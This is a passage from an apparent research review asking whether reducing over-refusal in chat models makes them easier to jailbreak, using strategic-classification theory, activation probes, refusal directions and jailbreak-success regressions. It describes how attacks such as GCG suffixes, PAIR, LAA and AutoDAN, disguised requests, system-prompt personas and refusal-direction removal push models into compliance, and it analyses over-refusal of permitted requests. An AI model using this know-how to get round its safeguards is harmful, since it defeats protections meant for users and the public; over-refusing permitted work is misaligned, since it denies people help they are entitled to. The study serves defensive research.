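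Real images are easier to separate. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each image to the nearest one with a different label in four standard datasets. Among training images, the smallest such distance was about 3 times the usual attack limit for photographs of house numbers, about 7 times for two other datasets, and 36 times for a subset of ImageNet. These figures leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images.

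If two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each point to the nearer class is both accurate and robust. Moving an example by less than r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from the other, so its label doesn't change. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from training methods and not from the data.

The methods of the time still showed a conflict between accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, ordinary training gave 94% accuracy without an attack and 0% with one. The strictest version of TRADES gave 84% and 49%. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised both figures, to 85% and 52%. This small gain means that the earlier classifier had not reached the limit of what was possible. However, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*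 (2024) presents a theorem, "No Free Robustness", showing that a learning algorithm may be unable to find a robust classifier even when a perfectly robust one exists and an accurate one is easy to learn.

The same reasoning applies to defences against jailbreaks. *TERM* (2026) compares eight defences that work while a model is running, including its own. Its defence blocked the largest share of attacks and refused the fewest harmless prompts on all three main models. Developers using any of the other seven could therefore have reduced both kinds of error by switching to it. A trade-off is unavoidable only for a model that already makes the best possible use of the information in a prompt.

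The image classes have a gap between them, but it is less clear that harmful and permitted requests do. Questions about a poison range by small steps from its history to its symptoms, its dose and how to make it. Wherever a policy draws a line in that sequence, some requests will be close to it on both sides. A gap might still exist in a model's activations if the model has learned in training to represent the two sides differently.

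### Strategic classification

In the image experiments, the attacker is an outsider who tampers with someone else's data. Strategic classification fits refusals better, because the people who submit the inputs choose them and all want the same outcome. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that learns that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school uses this fact for admissions, parents can buy books that nobody reads to improve their children's chances.

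They show that the school's problem is simple when the cost of changing an input from x to y is max(0, g(y) − h(x)) for some functions g and h, a form they call separable. The school's best rule is then a single threshold on g, set higher to allow for what applicants are willing to spend.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, study how this higher bar affects honest people. In their model, an institution accepts everyone whose likelihood of being qualified is above a threshold τ. With no gaming, the most accurate threshold is τ₀ = 0.5. When people can make themselves look more qualified at some cost, the most accurate threshold is τ* ≥ τ₀. The "social burden" is the average cost a qualified person would have to bear to be accepted. It never falls as the threshold rises, and any threshold more accurate than τ₀ under gaming imposes a greater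 burden than τ₀.

The theorem's two main conditions are that people respond optimally to the rule, and that looking more qualified always takes more effort while looking less qualified takes none.

For a chat model, acceptance means answering, qualified people are those with permitted requests, and gaming means jailbreaking. A developer who expects jailbreaks makes the model stricter, which burdens people with borderline requests. The margin argument is the same theorem in reverse, since a developer who eases that burden by moving from τ* towards τ₀ gives up some protection against jailbreaks. Both directions require a measure of how hard it is to change a prompt, but not a distance between prompts.

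The worked model can show what honest users pay. Assume equal numbers of borderline and harmful requests, with both kinds of error counting equally. Without attackers, the best threshold on the harm score is 2.0, and the model refuses 16% of borderline requests. If attackers have a reach of 1.5 and honest users never reword anything, the best threshold is 1.25, and the model refuses 40%. (A lower threshold is stricter here, because the scale measures harm.)

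In the model of Milli and colleagues, honest users adapt too. If they can also lower their scores by 1.5, the best threshold becomes 0.5. Only 16% of borderline requests then fail, the same share as without attackers, but another 53% succeed only after users make the effort to reword them. In practice, some users will give up when a chat model refuses their request instead of rewording it.

The burden also falls unevenly. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. In a simple model of how hard it is to raise a score, requiring a higher score for loans widened the difference in burden between the two groups. Nurses and security researchers could be in a similar position with chat models, since their ordinary work questions resemble harmful ones.

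The theorem also implies that loosening the threshold sometimes involves no trade-off. A threshold stricter than τ* is worse on both counts, so a developer who started there could improve overall accuracy by relaxing it. The model would answer additional harmful requests, but the additional correct answers to permitted requests would outnumber them. A developer who considers one harmful answer much worse than one mistaken refusal would set τ* at a stricter point.

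Another case follows from a step in the proof, which shows that if everyone responds optimally, each person heads for the easiest point the classifier accepts. The classifier's strictness then depends only on that point. If a model has a weakness that every attacker knows and can easily use, refusing borderline requests elsewhere gives no protection against them. Loosening the model would then do no further damage, but real attackers are rarely so well informed.

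The developer's ranking of prompts also matters. The theorem concerns an institution that knows exactly how likely each person is to be qualified. A chat model's judgement of harm is much rougher, so it could still get better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. But the best rule may be hard to find. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for general costs, even approximating it closely is computationally intractable in the worst case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to finding rules that are only better than their immediate neighbours, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. These results make it unlikely that any developer's current model has the best possible rule.

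### Distance without a ruler

The theory of robust error needs a limit on how far an attacker can move an example. Zhang, Xing and colleagues acknowledge that "imperceptible similarity" is hard to define, so, like most researchers, they limit the numerical change instead. In the image experiments described in Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), an attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.3 on handwritten digits, or by 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

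No such number exists for prompts. Adding "not" can reverse what a prompt asks for, while wrapping a request in a 500-word story can leave it unchanged. Distances between activations are easy to compute, but they depend on the model and the layer. Training also changes them, so margins measured before and after training would be on different scales.

The split between ordinary and boundary error still holds if we replace the ε-ball with the set of all prompts that ask for the same thing. Boundary error is then the share of harmful requests that the model refuses in plain wording but would answer in some other wording. Each request has an enormous number of possible wordings, and for many models nearly every harmful request may have one that gets an answer.

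The argument therefore needs a limit on the attacker's effort. Robey reports that the PAIR attack took an average of 34 seconds and about $0.03 to find a successful jailbreak on one set of test requests. Boundary error becomes measurable again once the attacker has a fixed budget of dollars, minutes or attempts. Any conclusion must then state that budget, because loosening a model could help an attacker who tries for a minute but make no difference to one who tries for a week.

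### Labels that depend on policy

Whether a model should explain how to pick a lock, unlike whether an image shows a cat, depends on the developer's policy, and reasonable people may disagree about it. Robey describes a benchmark whose harmful behaviours were "chosen with reference to OpenAI's usage policies". The researchers chose an automatic judge of whether a jailbreak had worked by comparing six candidates with the majority vote of three expert annotators. A different policy or different annotators would give a different attack success rate for the same replies.

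The result about image classes is less reassuring for requests with disputed labels. The dataset of house numbers contained one duplicate image with more than one label, and Yang and colleagues could leave it out and still find a gap between classes. Leaving out every request with a disputed label would remove many of the borderline requests that the margin argument is about. If the same prompt is harmful under one reading of the policy and permitted under another, the distance between the classes is zero, and no classifier can satisfy both readings.

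Developers can also change the policy when they train a model to refuse less. Suppose a developer decides to permit questions about lock-picking and trains the model to answer them. A jailbreak test written under the old policy would count those answers as successful attacks, which would appear to confirm the margin argument even though the answers are correct under the new policy. To test the argument fairly, a researcher has to judge the model by the same policy before and after training, and preferably count only harmful answers that both policies forbid.

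### Softening and disguising a request

A person whose request for malware has been refused can lower its harm score, and so bring it closer to the boundary, in two ways. He can soften the request by asking for less, for instance how antivirus programs recognise malware. Or he can still ask for the working program but disguise the request, as in the story about the debugging class. Only the disguise is an attack, because the policy may well permit the softened request.

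*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) formalises this distinction. Gaming changes the classifier's prediction but not the true label, while improvement changes both. In one example, a company favours job applicants who contribute to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, the rule encourages improvement. But if good programmers merely tend to contribute more, others can game the rule by contributing without gaining any skill.

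In the original theory, Hardt and colleagues judge the classifier by each person's input before any changes, so they treat every change as gaming rather than improvement. In their spam example, accepting a message after the spammer had removed the malware link would still count as an error. For a chat model, answering a softened request can be the right outcome. Miller and colleagues note that classifiers designed without distinguishing gaming from improvement can be "unduly conservative".

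This means that reworded prompts clustered near the boundary aren't necessarily attacks. In the worked model, raising the threshold from 1.0 to 1.5 let through another 19.1% of harmful requests that attackers had reworded with a reach of 1.5. If 60% of those prompts had been softened until the policy permitted them, and the rest disguised, only 7.6 points of the increase would be harmful answers, and the other 11.5 would be a benefit. To tell the two apart, researchers need to check whether each reply contains what the attacker originally requested, rather than count every reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack.

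In newer work, *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) studies learning when every change people make is a genuine improvement, as when a student studies to pass an entrance test. Building on it, Sharma and Sun (2025) find in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* that strict classifiers do well. Sharma and Sun don't count rejecting a qualified person as an error if that person could reach an accepted point with some effort. Wrongly accepting someone is more serious, because a growing number of people may exploit the mistake.

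When a model refuses a permitted request and answers only a softened version, the user gets less than the policy allows. This happens, for example, to a nurse who asks about dangerous doses and gets an answer only to a vaguer question. If users could always get what they needed by rephrasing, over-refusal would matter less, and developers would have less reason to loosen their models.

Loosening could also lead people to disguise a harmful request instead of asking for something less harmful. In one type of equilibrium in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), a stricter threshold leads most unqualified people to improve, because gaming alone no longer gets them accepted. With a looser threshold, many of them game instead. In the worked model, a disguise worth 1.5 units lowers a request's score from 3 to 1.5. That is still too high for a threshold of 1.0, so the person also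 has to ask for something less harmful. At a threshold of 1.5, the disguise is sufficient. Loosening can therefore produce harmful answers for people who would otherwise have made a less harmful request, an effect that the usual margin argument omits.

In practice, people can game a classifier and improve at the same time. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) drops the assumption that changing one's features leaves the true label unchanged, and *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) studies people who can do both when the classifier receives only the features they report. A chat model also has to rely on what users report. A nurse who mentions her job to explain a question about overdoses and a poisoner who claims the same job may send identical prompts. If they do, training can't teach the model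 to tell them apart, and the policy has to give both people the same answer.

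## Where borderline requests lie inside models

The first premise of the margin argument is that borderline requests lie near the refusal boundary. Researchers have tested this by comparing a model's activations for harmful prompts, everyday harmless prompts, and harmless prompts that the model refuses. In several models, the activations for refused harmless prompts resemble those for harmful prompts, though some of the resemblance may come from shared vocabulary. Many other borderline requests don't show this resemblance.

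### Choosing prompts by their activations

Pan and colleagues looked for the boundary by plotting each prompt's last-token activation from the model's final layer. They first reduced each activation to two numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Harmful and benign prompts formed separate clusters, and prompts that models tend to refuse wrongly often lay where the clusters meet.

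They then used this pattern to find more such prompts, with a method called Representation-Aware Safety Sampling (RASS). A language model wrote harmful prompts and reworded each into five that sound harmful but aren't, and two other models removed any that were still harmful. One of the resulting prompts asks for a humorous picture of a politician that respects the politician's rights. Pan and colleagues collected 120 reworded prompts per language that a panel of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek-R1 models commonly refused. These "anchors" gave them a direction in the PCA plot:

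v = average position of the refused harmless anchors − average position of the harmful anchors

RASS scores each remaining prompt by the cosine of the angle between v and the line from the harmful average to that prompt. A score of 1 means the prompt lies exactly in the direction of the refused harmless anchors. The 100 highest-scoring prompts in each of 12 categories and seven languages make up a test called MORBench. The table compares refusals of its English prompts with refusals of the pool they came from.

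| Model | Ordinary pool | MORBench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 6.0% | 61.3% |
| LLaMA2 13B | 5.7% | 32.8% |
| LLaMA2 70B | 5.6% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 5.2% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Baichuan2 13B | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 1.5% | 4.3% |

LLaMA2-7B was ten times as likely to refuse the selected prompts, so its activations clearly carry information about which harmless prompts it will refuse. The evidence that these prompts lie near the boundary is weaker, because RASS never locates the boundary and its score depends only on direction. If the harmful average is at (0, 0) and the refused harmless average is at (2, 0), prompts at (1, 0) and (6, 0) both score 1, although the second could be far from the boundary, among the benign prompts.

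The method also starts from prompts that models had refused, and prompts that resemble those will lie near refused prompts. Baichuan2 and ChatGLM3, which were not on the panel, refused only a few percent of the prompts in MORBench. Even LLaMA2-7B refused 16% of the Japanese prompts and 1% of the Italian ones.

Pan and colleagues turned off the randomness in the models' answers, so a refusal rate near 50% does not show that the prompts lie on the boundary. A rate of 61% could mean that 61% of the prompts lie far on the refused side and the rest lie far on the other.

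The choice of borderline prompts also affects the result. OR-Bench is a set of about 80,000 machine-written prompts that sound harmful, with a "hard" subset of about 1,000. In LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, Pan and colleagues found that prompts from the full set, which models rarely refuse, lay close to benign prompts, while the hard subset lay closer to harmful ones. Their first plots, which suggested a boundary, used the hard subset.

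The premise therefore seems to hold better for borderline requests that models refuse than for borderline requests in general. An ordinary pool of borderline requests consists mostly of prompts that the model already answers, and these may be too far from the boundary for training on them to move it much.

Pan and colleagues assume that harmful prompts cross the same boundary from the other side, but they did not include jailbreak prompts, so they couldn't test this with their plots.

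### Classifiers trained on activations

Zhang and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to study Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The prompts were 100 malicious ones from WildJailbreak, 100 over-refused ones from OR-Bench, and 100 benign ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They screened the benign prompts to remove any that a model might wrongly refuse.

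At each layer, Zhang and colleagues trained two kinds of probe, a support vector machine and a small neural network, to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. They used 70% of the prompts for training and 30% for testing, and both kinds of probe were highly accurate. They then applied the probes to the over-refused prompts, which were not used in training, and the probes classified these much as they classified malicious prompts.

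Another test suggests that over-refused prompts lie near the boundary rather than deep among the harmful ones. The researchers used a technique called LogitLens to convert Llama3-8B's activations at each layer into the words those activations made most likely. Benign prompts produced words such as "sure" and "glad", malicious prompts produced words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and over-refused prompts produced words of both kinds.

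Zhang and colleagues infer that if over-refused and malicious prompts have similar activations, training a model to refuse the malicious ones will also make it more likely to refuse the others. They call this inevitable, although the defence they then built reduced both attack success and over-refusal in Llama3-8B. The margin argument is the reverse inference, that training a model to answer over-refused prompts will also make it more likely to answer malicious ones.

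The inference depends on what the probes learned. Everyday instructions and malicious prompts differ in subject, vocabulary and tone as well as in harmfulness, so a probe could separate them by detecting alarming words. Over-refused prompts contain such words by design.

Suppose each prompt has two coordinates, x for alarming wording and y for harmful purpose. Everyday prompts are at (0, 0), malicious ones at (4, 2), and the question about killing a Python process is at (4, 0). The line halfway between the everyday and malicious prompts is 2x + y = 5. For the Python question, 2x + y is 8, so it falls on the malicious side. But the line y = 1 separates it from the malicious prompts, so a model could learn to answer it without answering them.

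*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) gives some evidence that models do hold the second kind of information. The researchers studied Falcon-Mamba-7B because its architecture differs from that of most language models. They matched harmful and harmless prompts for wording and sentence structure, so that a classifier given only these features ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. A probe of the model's activations did so 95% of the time.

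Plots can hide such a distinction. The two dimensions in Zhang and colleagues' plot of Llama3-8B's final layer accounted for 47% of the variation in the activations. They treat this as the major part, but it is less than half. PCA also keeps the directions in which prompts vary most, which may not be the ones that determine refusal. In the example with two numbers, a plot of wording alone would put the Python question exactly on top of the malicious prompts.

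### A probe's line and the refusal boundary

A prompt can be close to a probe's line but far from the refusal boundary, or the reverse, because the probe separates prompts by a researcher's labels and the boundary separates them by whether the model refuses. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), the model refused 59% of harmless prompts with alarming wording, even though their average score on a probe for harm was only 0.23, compared with 0.98 for harmful prompts.

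One explanation is that models have separate signals for harmfulness and refusal, as *HARC* describes. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues that found the harmfulness signal at the last token of the instruction and the refusal signal at later tokens. A probe could then correctly classify a borderline request as harmless while a later step in the model still produced a refusal.

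Clear separation between groups of prompts isn't enough to explain refusal either. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) compares three forms of prompt in 108 matched sets. A classifier that assigned each prompt to the nearest group average identified the form of at least 323 of the 324 prompts at every layer, including the first. The activations became strongly connected to refusal only in later layers.

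A more direct test of the premise would measure behaviour by pushing a refused prompt's activation towards compliance in small steps and recording how far it had to move before the model answered half the time. If borderline requests needed much smaller pushes than plainly harmful ones, they would be near the boundary, as the margin argument requires. The result would still depend on the direction of the push.

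### Refused prompts among answered ones

Borderline requests and jailbreak prompts could be near different parts of the boundary, so being near it may not be enough for the margin argument to hold. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct harmless tasks involving alarming text, such as translating into French a question about making chlorine gas. In the model's middle layers, activations grouped mainly by task. The translation requests that the model refused lay among those it answered, away from the harmful prompts.

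If refused and answered translation requests lie close together, the boundary must run between them, as the first premise implies. But there may be few harmful prompts on the refused side of that stretch of the boundary. Moving that stretch would then let the model answer the refused translation requests without helping someone who wanted instructions for making the gas.

Maskey and colleagues also compared the direction from answered harmless prompts to refused harmless prompts with the direction from answered harmless prompts to refused harmful ones. At layer 17, the cosine between them was 0.41 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Joad, Hawasly and colleagues made a similar comparison in Gemma-2-9B in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) and found a cosine of only about 0.10. Noise in the estimates doesn't seem to explain the low figure, since the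 directions for refused harmless prompts estimated from separate halves of the data had a cosine of 0.77. The cosine rose to 0.39 when they took the harmful direction from XSTest, which has safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording.

The evidence from Maskey and colleagues includes only 48 wrongly refused prompts from two tasks, and prompts for the same task share a template that makes their activations more similar. Their probe separated wrongly refused prompts from harmful ones almost perfectly starting at the first layer, but they warn that it may have relied on differences in wording between the source datasets. Zhang and colleagues' experiment has the same weakness, although there it exaggerates the overlap instead of the separation.

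The steering experiments suggest that wrongful refusals are partly separate from refusals of harmful prompts. Removing the general refusal direction cut wrongful refusals from 55% to 25%, but it also cut refusals of harmful prompts from 65% to 20%. Steering tailored to each task did better on both measures. It eliminated wrongful refusals, but the model then refused only 30% of harmful prompts, less than half the original rate.

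### Several refusal directions

The direction between two averages is one of many that affect refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for others by starting with a random vector and repeatedly adjusting it to meet three goals. Adding the vector to the activations of harmless prompts should cause refusals. Removing it from the activations of harmful prompts should produce answers, and removing it from those of harmless prompts should change the answers as little as possible.

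They extended the search to sets of perpendicular vectors b₁, …, bₙ for which every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it,

also controls refusal. These mixtures form a cone. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and had up to 14 billion parameters. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the mixtures worked poorly, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

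Removing one direction in an early layer can weaken another in a later layer, even if the two are perpendicular. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore trained directions to pass a test stricter than being perpendicular, and found several for which removing one leaves the strength of the others almost unchanged throughout the network. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together made the model answer more harmful requests, and removing four had a greater effect than removing the ordinary refusal direction.

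They conclude that several independent mechanisms control refusal. The boundary could still be flat, because a prompt can cross a flat boundary in many directions. In the example with two numbers, a model that refuses when 2x + y > 5 has a flat boundary, and increasing either the alarming wording or the harmful purpose enough leads to refusal.

Several directions do mean that there is more than one way to loosen a model. Suppose an attacker has toned down the wording of a request for malware, moving it from (4, 2) to (2, 2). Its score is 6, so the model refuses it. The developer wants the model to answer the Python question, which scores 8, and could do this in two ways:

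| Rule for refusing | Python question (4, 0) | Disguised malware request (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 2x + y > 5 | Refused | Refused |
| Higher threshold: 2x + y > 8.5 | Answered | Answered |
| Different weights: x + 2y > 5 | Answered | Refused |

The higher threshold makes the model easier to jailbreak, as the margin argument predicts. But the different weights make it slightly harder, because the attacker now has to reduce the alarming wording to 1 rather than 1.5.

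Wollschläger and colleagues found a difference of this kind in Gemma 2 2B. They added increasing amounts of either their optimised direction or the ordinary refusal direction, then measured how often the model refused harmful requests and the safe prompts in XSTest. At any given rate of over-refusal, the optimised direction made the model refuse at least as many harmful requests as the ordinary one did, and often more. The trade-off between refusing safe prompts and answering harmful ones therefore depends on which direction is added. However, they measured this in only one small model, and they made it stricter rather than looser.

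Joad and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They computed 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, such as refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Many of the directions were far apart, but steering along any of them made three models refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models refused. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob, which would fit the margin argument well.

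Their main comparison used steering so strong that the models refused nearly everything in most cases, and all directions will look alike at that extreme. Their results for Gemma-2-9B at a range of strengths show more variation. At the settings where it refused 98% of harmful prompts, it refused between 65% and 88% of harmless ones. All 11 directions were also simple differences between averages, whereas Wollschläger and colleagues optimised theirs to limit side effects. Steering with such simple directions may act much like a threshold shift even if a more careful change to the same model would not.

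### Paraphrases on both sides of the boundary

The boundary can also be irregular on a small scale. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* introduces ParaGuard, a set of 10,724 prompts intended to be harmless. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each of 2,000 borderline prompts from existing tests, then filtered the results for similarity and safety. They gave the prompts to nine models with randomness turned off, so if a model answered one wording and refused another, the wording caused the difference. Refusal rates ranged from 1.9% for Qwen2.5 7B to 62% for Llama 2 13B.

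For each refused prompt, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered. They calculated a "confusion index" from differences between the prompts in their tokens, the probabilities the model gave those tokens, and how predictable the whole text was to the model. An index of 0.75 or more counted as severe confusion. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused 4.7% of the prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals showed severe confusion, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

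That hundredfold difference comes largely from the cutoff. The average index was 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, with a standard deviation below 0.04 in each model. If the scores follow bell curves, over a third of Mistral's refusals and about 1% of Qwen's would fall above the 0.75 cutoff. The index also rises when two prompts differ more, so a high value may mean only that the nearest answered prompt was not a close paraphrase. The similarity filter accepted paraphrases with a cosine similarity of only 0.60 to the original, so some may have changed its meaning.

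The researchers report that confusion was most common in the least justified refusals. In Mistral 7B, 19 of 32 refusals of low-risk prompts that stayed close to the original wording were severely confused, compared with 5 of 18 refusals of reworded prompts that looked riskier. The samples are small, but the results are consistent with a model that sometimes reacts to a particular word rather than the whole request.

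If a model often refuses one wording of a borderline request but answers a paraphrase, many refused borderline requests are only a few words away from an answer. The first premise would then be true of distances in wording, regardless of the distances between activations. But training the model on borderline requests would be less likely to shift such an irregular boundary as a whole. If refusals of harmful requests are equally irregular, an attacker could reword a prompt until the model answers, even if no developer has trained the model to refuse less.

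## How jailbreak prompts cross from refusal to compliance

The third premise of the margin argument is that attackers push harmful prompts up to the refusal boundary, and that many of these prompts stop just short of it. Researchers have tested parts of this premise. They have measured how attacks move a prompt's activation, and have found that in several small open models, prompts that start closer to compliance are easier to jailbreak. But attacks reach compliance in different ways, and moving the boundary should help only some of them.

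### Starting position and push

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied suffixes, the strings of characters that GCG appends to a request. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions, then tried each suffix on the other 99 questions. This gave 990,000 question-suffix pairs for each of four models: Qwen2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. A language model judged whether each reply was a jailbreak, and a human checker agreed with it on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000 replies.

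They measured three quantities for each pair. Let r be the refusal direction, a the activation at the end of the question alone, and a′ the activation with the suffix added.

starting alignment = a · r

push = a · r − a′ · r

sideways movement = the length of the part of a′ − a that is perpendicular to r

A prompt's starting alignment minus its push is a′ · r, its final position along the refusal direction. If the boundary were a flat surface perpendicular to r, only this final position would matter, and sideways movement would make no difference. A question could end up on the answered side because it started close to the boundary or because it got a large push.

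Ball and colleagues used logistic regression to predict whether a suffix would succeed, first from each quantity alone and then from all three together. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of success when a quantity rises by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks results with p < 0.001.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting alignment, alone | 0.31 | −1.54* | 0.08 | 0.07 |
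| Starting alignment, joint | −1.29* | −4.85* | −1.38* | −0.18 |
| Push, alone | 2.59* | 2.87* | 3.56* | 1.28* |
| Push, joint | 3.05* | 3.45* | 3.61* | 1.06* |
| Sideways movement, alone | 1.44* | 0.08* | 2.54* | 1.06* |
| Sideways movement, joint | 0.29* | −0.78* | −0.28* | 0.53* |

The joint results support a margin effect in three of the four models. For Qwen, a coefficient of −1.29 means that a question one standard deviation more aligned with refusal has about 0.28 times the odds of a jailbreak (e^−1.29), given the same push and sideways movement. In Llama-3.2-1B, starting alignment made no clear difference. The regression also explained the least variation in success on that model, 19% compared with 50% to 69% in the others.

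Push had the largest coefficient in every model except Vicuna. That exception may be due more to the questions than to how Vicuna refuses. Vicuna's questions had the widest spread of starting positions, so one standard deviation covers more distance there, and starting alignment would have a larger coefficient even if a unit of it mattered as much as a unit of push. In Qwen and the two Llama models, sideways movement mattered less once the regression included starting alignment and push, which is closer to what a flat boundary would imply. Sideways movement probably looked important alone because the suffixes that pushed hardest also moved activations furthest sideways. In Vicuna, however, its coefficient went from 0.08 to −0.78, so among pairs with the same starting alignment and push, more sideways movement went with fewer jailbreaks, which a flat boundary perpendicular to r would not produce.

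Starting alignment alone predicted success only in Vicuna. This may be partly because suffixes tend to push questions further when they start further along the refusal direction. For example, if two questions start at 3 and 5, the threshold is 2, and a suffix moves both to 1, then the suffix has pushed them by 2 and 4 and works on both. Comparing only questions that received equal pushes hides this effect. Another possible reason is lack of data, since each model had 990,000 pairs but only 100 starting positions.

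In the earlier worked model, every attacker had the same attack reach. If attacks push prompts farther when they start farther from the boundary, that assumption is wrong, and a large margin protects less than it does in the model. Loosening the boundary would still let more jailbreak prompts through, but the number would depend on how many end just short of the boundary, wherever they began.

The joint regression gives a rough idea of that number. For an average question and an average suffix, the chance of success was 2.9% in Qwen, 0.7% in Vicuna, 0.06% in Llama 2 and 0.14% in Llama 3.2. If loosening a model had the same effect as moving every question one standard deviation closer to compliance, the chances would rise to 9.8% in Qwen, 48% in Vicuna, 0.23% in Llama 2 and 0.17% in Llama 3.2. The increase would be disastrous in Vicuna but would hardly matter in the two Llama models, because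 the average pair would still be far from the boundary. Better-than-average suffixes would gain more. This calculation treats a correlation as a cause, and real training might move the boundary by much less than one standard deviation.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, suggests that starting far from the point of compliance gives a request limited protection against other attacks too. Without an attack, the share of unsafe replies ranged from 1.6% for violent crimes to 20.3% for sexual content. Under attack, the range narrowed to between 14.8% and 22.7%. If attacks lowered every request's harm score equally, the subjects would have stayed further apart. The rate for requests about child sexual exploitation rose from 5.2% to 14.8%, a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations on a bell curve. The same shift would have raised the rate for sexual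 content from 20.3% to 40%, but it fell to 17.7%. These figures are averages over many attacks, and some attacks may make a request harder to answer.

### Changing the system prompt

An unchanged jailbreak prompt can also start to work because the model has changed. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) took jailbreak prompts that three automated attacks had produced against seven open models in their default state. They then ran the same prompts after giving each model a system prompt (an operator's standing instructions) that described a personality, such as conscientious or anxious. None of these descriptions was about safety.

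For 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the success rate. The biggest rise was on Llama-2-7B, where the LAA attack went from 2% to 58%. Personalities could also make a model safer, as on Llama-3.1-8B, where the success rate of the AutoDAN attack fell from 54% to as little as 2%. The models did not answer plainly worded harmful requests in any state. The margin argument predicts this pattern when the boundary shifts slightly.

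Park and colleagues then looked for the movement inside Llama-2-13B. They trained a linear classifier on the last activation before the reply to predict whether an LAA prompt would succeed, and used the classifier's weights as an axis. Across the states, average position on this axis had a correlation of 0.94 with success rate.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because the classifier ranked a random success above a random failure about 97% of the time, so states with more successes were almost bound to have higher averages. A harder test applied the same axis to 15 role descriptions that users had shared online, such as tutors and data analysts. With these as system prompts, the success rate ranged from 4% to 64%, compared with 14% by default, and its correlation with position along the axis was 0.61. This is decent evidence that the axis captures something general about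 refusal in this model, but it does not show that movement along the axis causes the jailbreaks, and Park and colleagues don't claim that it does.

The results for Llama-2-7B are hard to explain with a single threshold. The system prompt that gave the model a conscientious personality raised LAA's success rate from 2% to 58% but left AutoDAN's at 16%. In the worked model, LAA's rise requires the threshold to move by about 2.3 standard deviations, which would also have raised AutoDAN's rate to about 90%. Each rate comes from only 50 requests, but the gap is too large to be sampling error. The system prompt therefore changed something that affected LAA prompts but not AutoDAN prompts.

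Refusal also varied by subject. When Park and colleagues ran LAA on 520 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B, 67% of those about terrorism were refused in every state, compared with only 12% of those about malicious software. The terrorism figure is imprecise because it is based on just 12 requests. Still, if a developer loosened this model equally on every subject, most of the new harmful answers would probably be on subjects where refusal was already weak.

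### More than one route to compliance

Ball and colleagues measured all movement relative to one direction. Gao and colleagues, who proposed the closed harmful region described earlier, think single-direction pictures like this come partly from small samples. Previous studies had plotted around 100 prompts of each type. In one plot, a straight line separated harmful from benign activations, and most jailbreak prompts fell on the benign side. With thousands of prompts, the harmful and benign groups overlapped, and about half of the jailbreak activations lay with the harmful ones.

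Gao and colleagues tested their alternative by adding random vectors of increasing length to the activations of harmful prompts in Vicuna-7B. Without an added vector, the model resisted more than 99% of the prompts. When the vectors were added in the first layer, its resistance fell sharply once they were between 10 and 20 units long.

Vicuna-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular one. A random push of 15 units typically moves an activation only about 0.2 units along the refusal direction in that layer. The model therefore stopped refusing after very little direct movement along the refusal direction, although later layers could have turned the push into a larger change. A long random push also disrupts much else in the model, so the experiment shows that refusal is fragile, but not that real jailbreak prompts work this way.

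The activations of real jailbreak prompts are better evidence. Gao and colleagues collected prompts from seven attacks and found that, at every layer, fewer than 40% of their activations lay inside the region that harmful prompts occupied. They then built a defence that pulls unusually high or low values in an activation back towards the layer's average. It brought the jailbreak activations back inside the region and blocked over 98% of attacks on average, while scores on tests of general ability fell by less than 2%.

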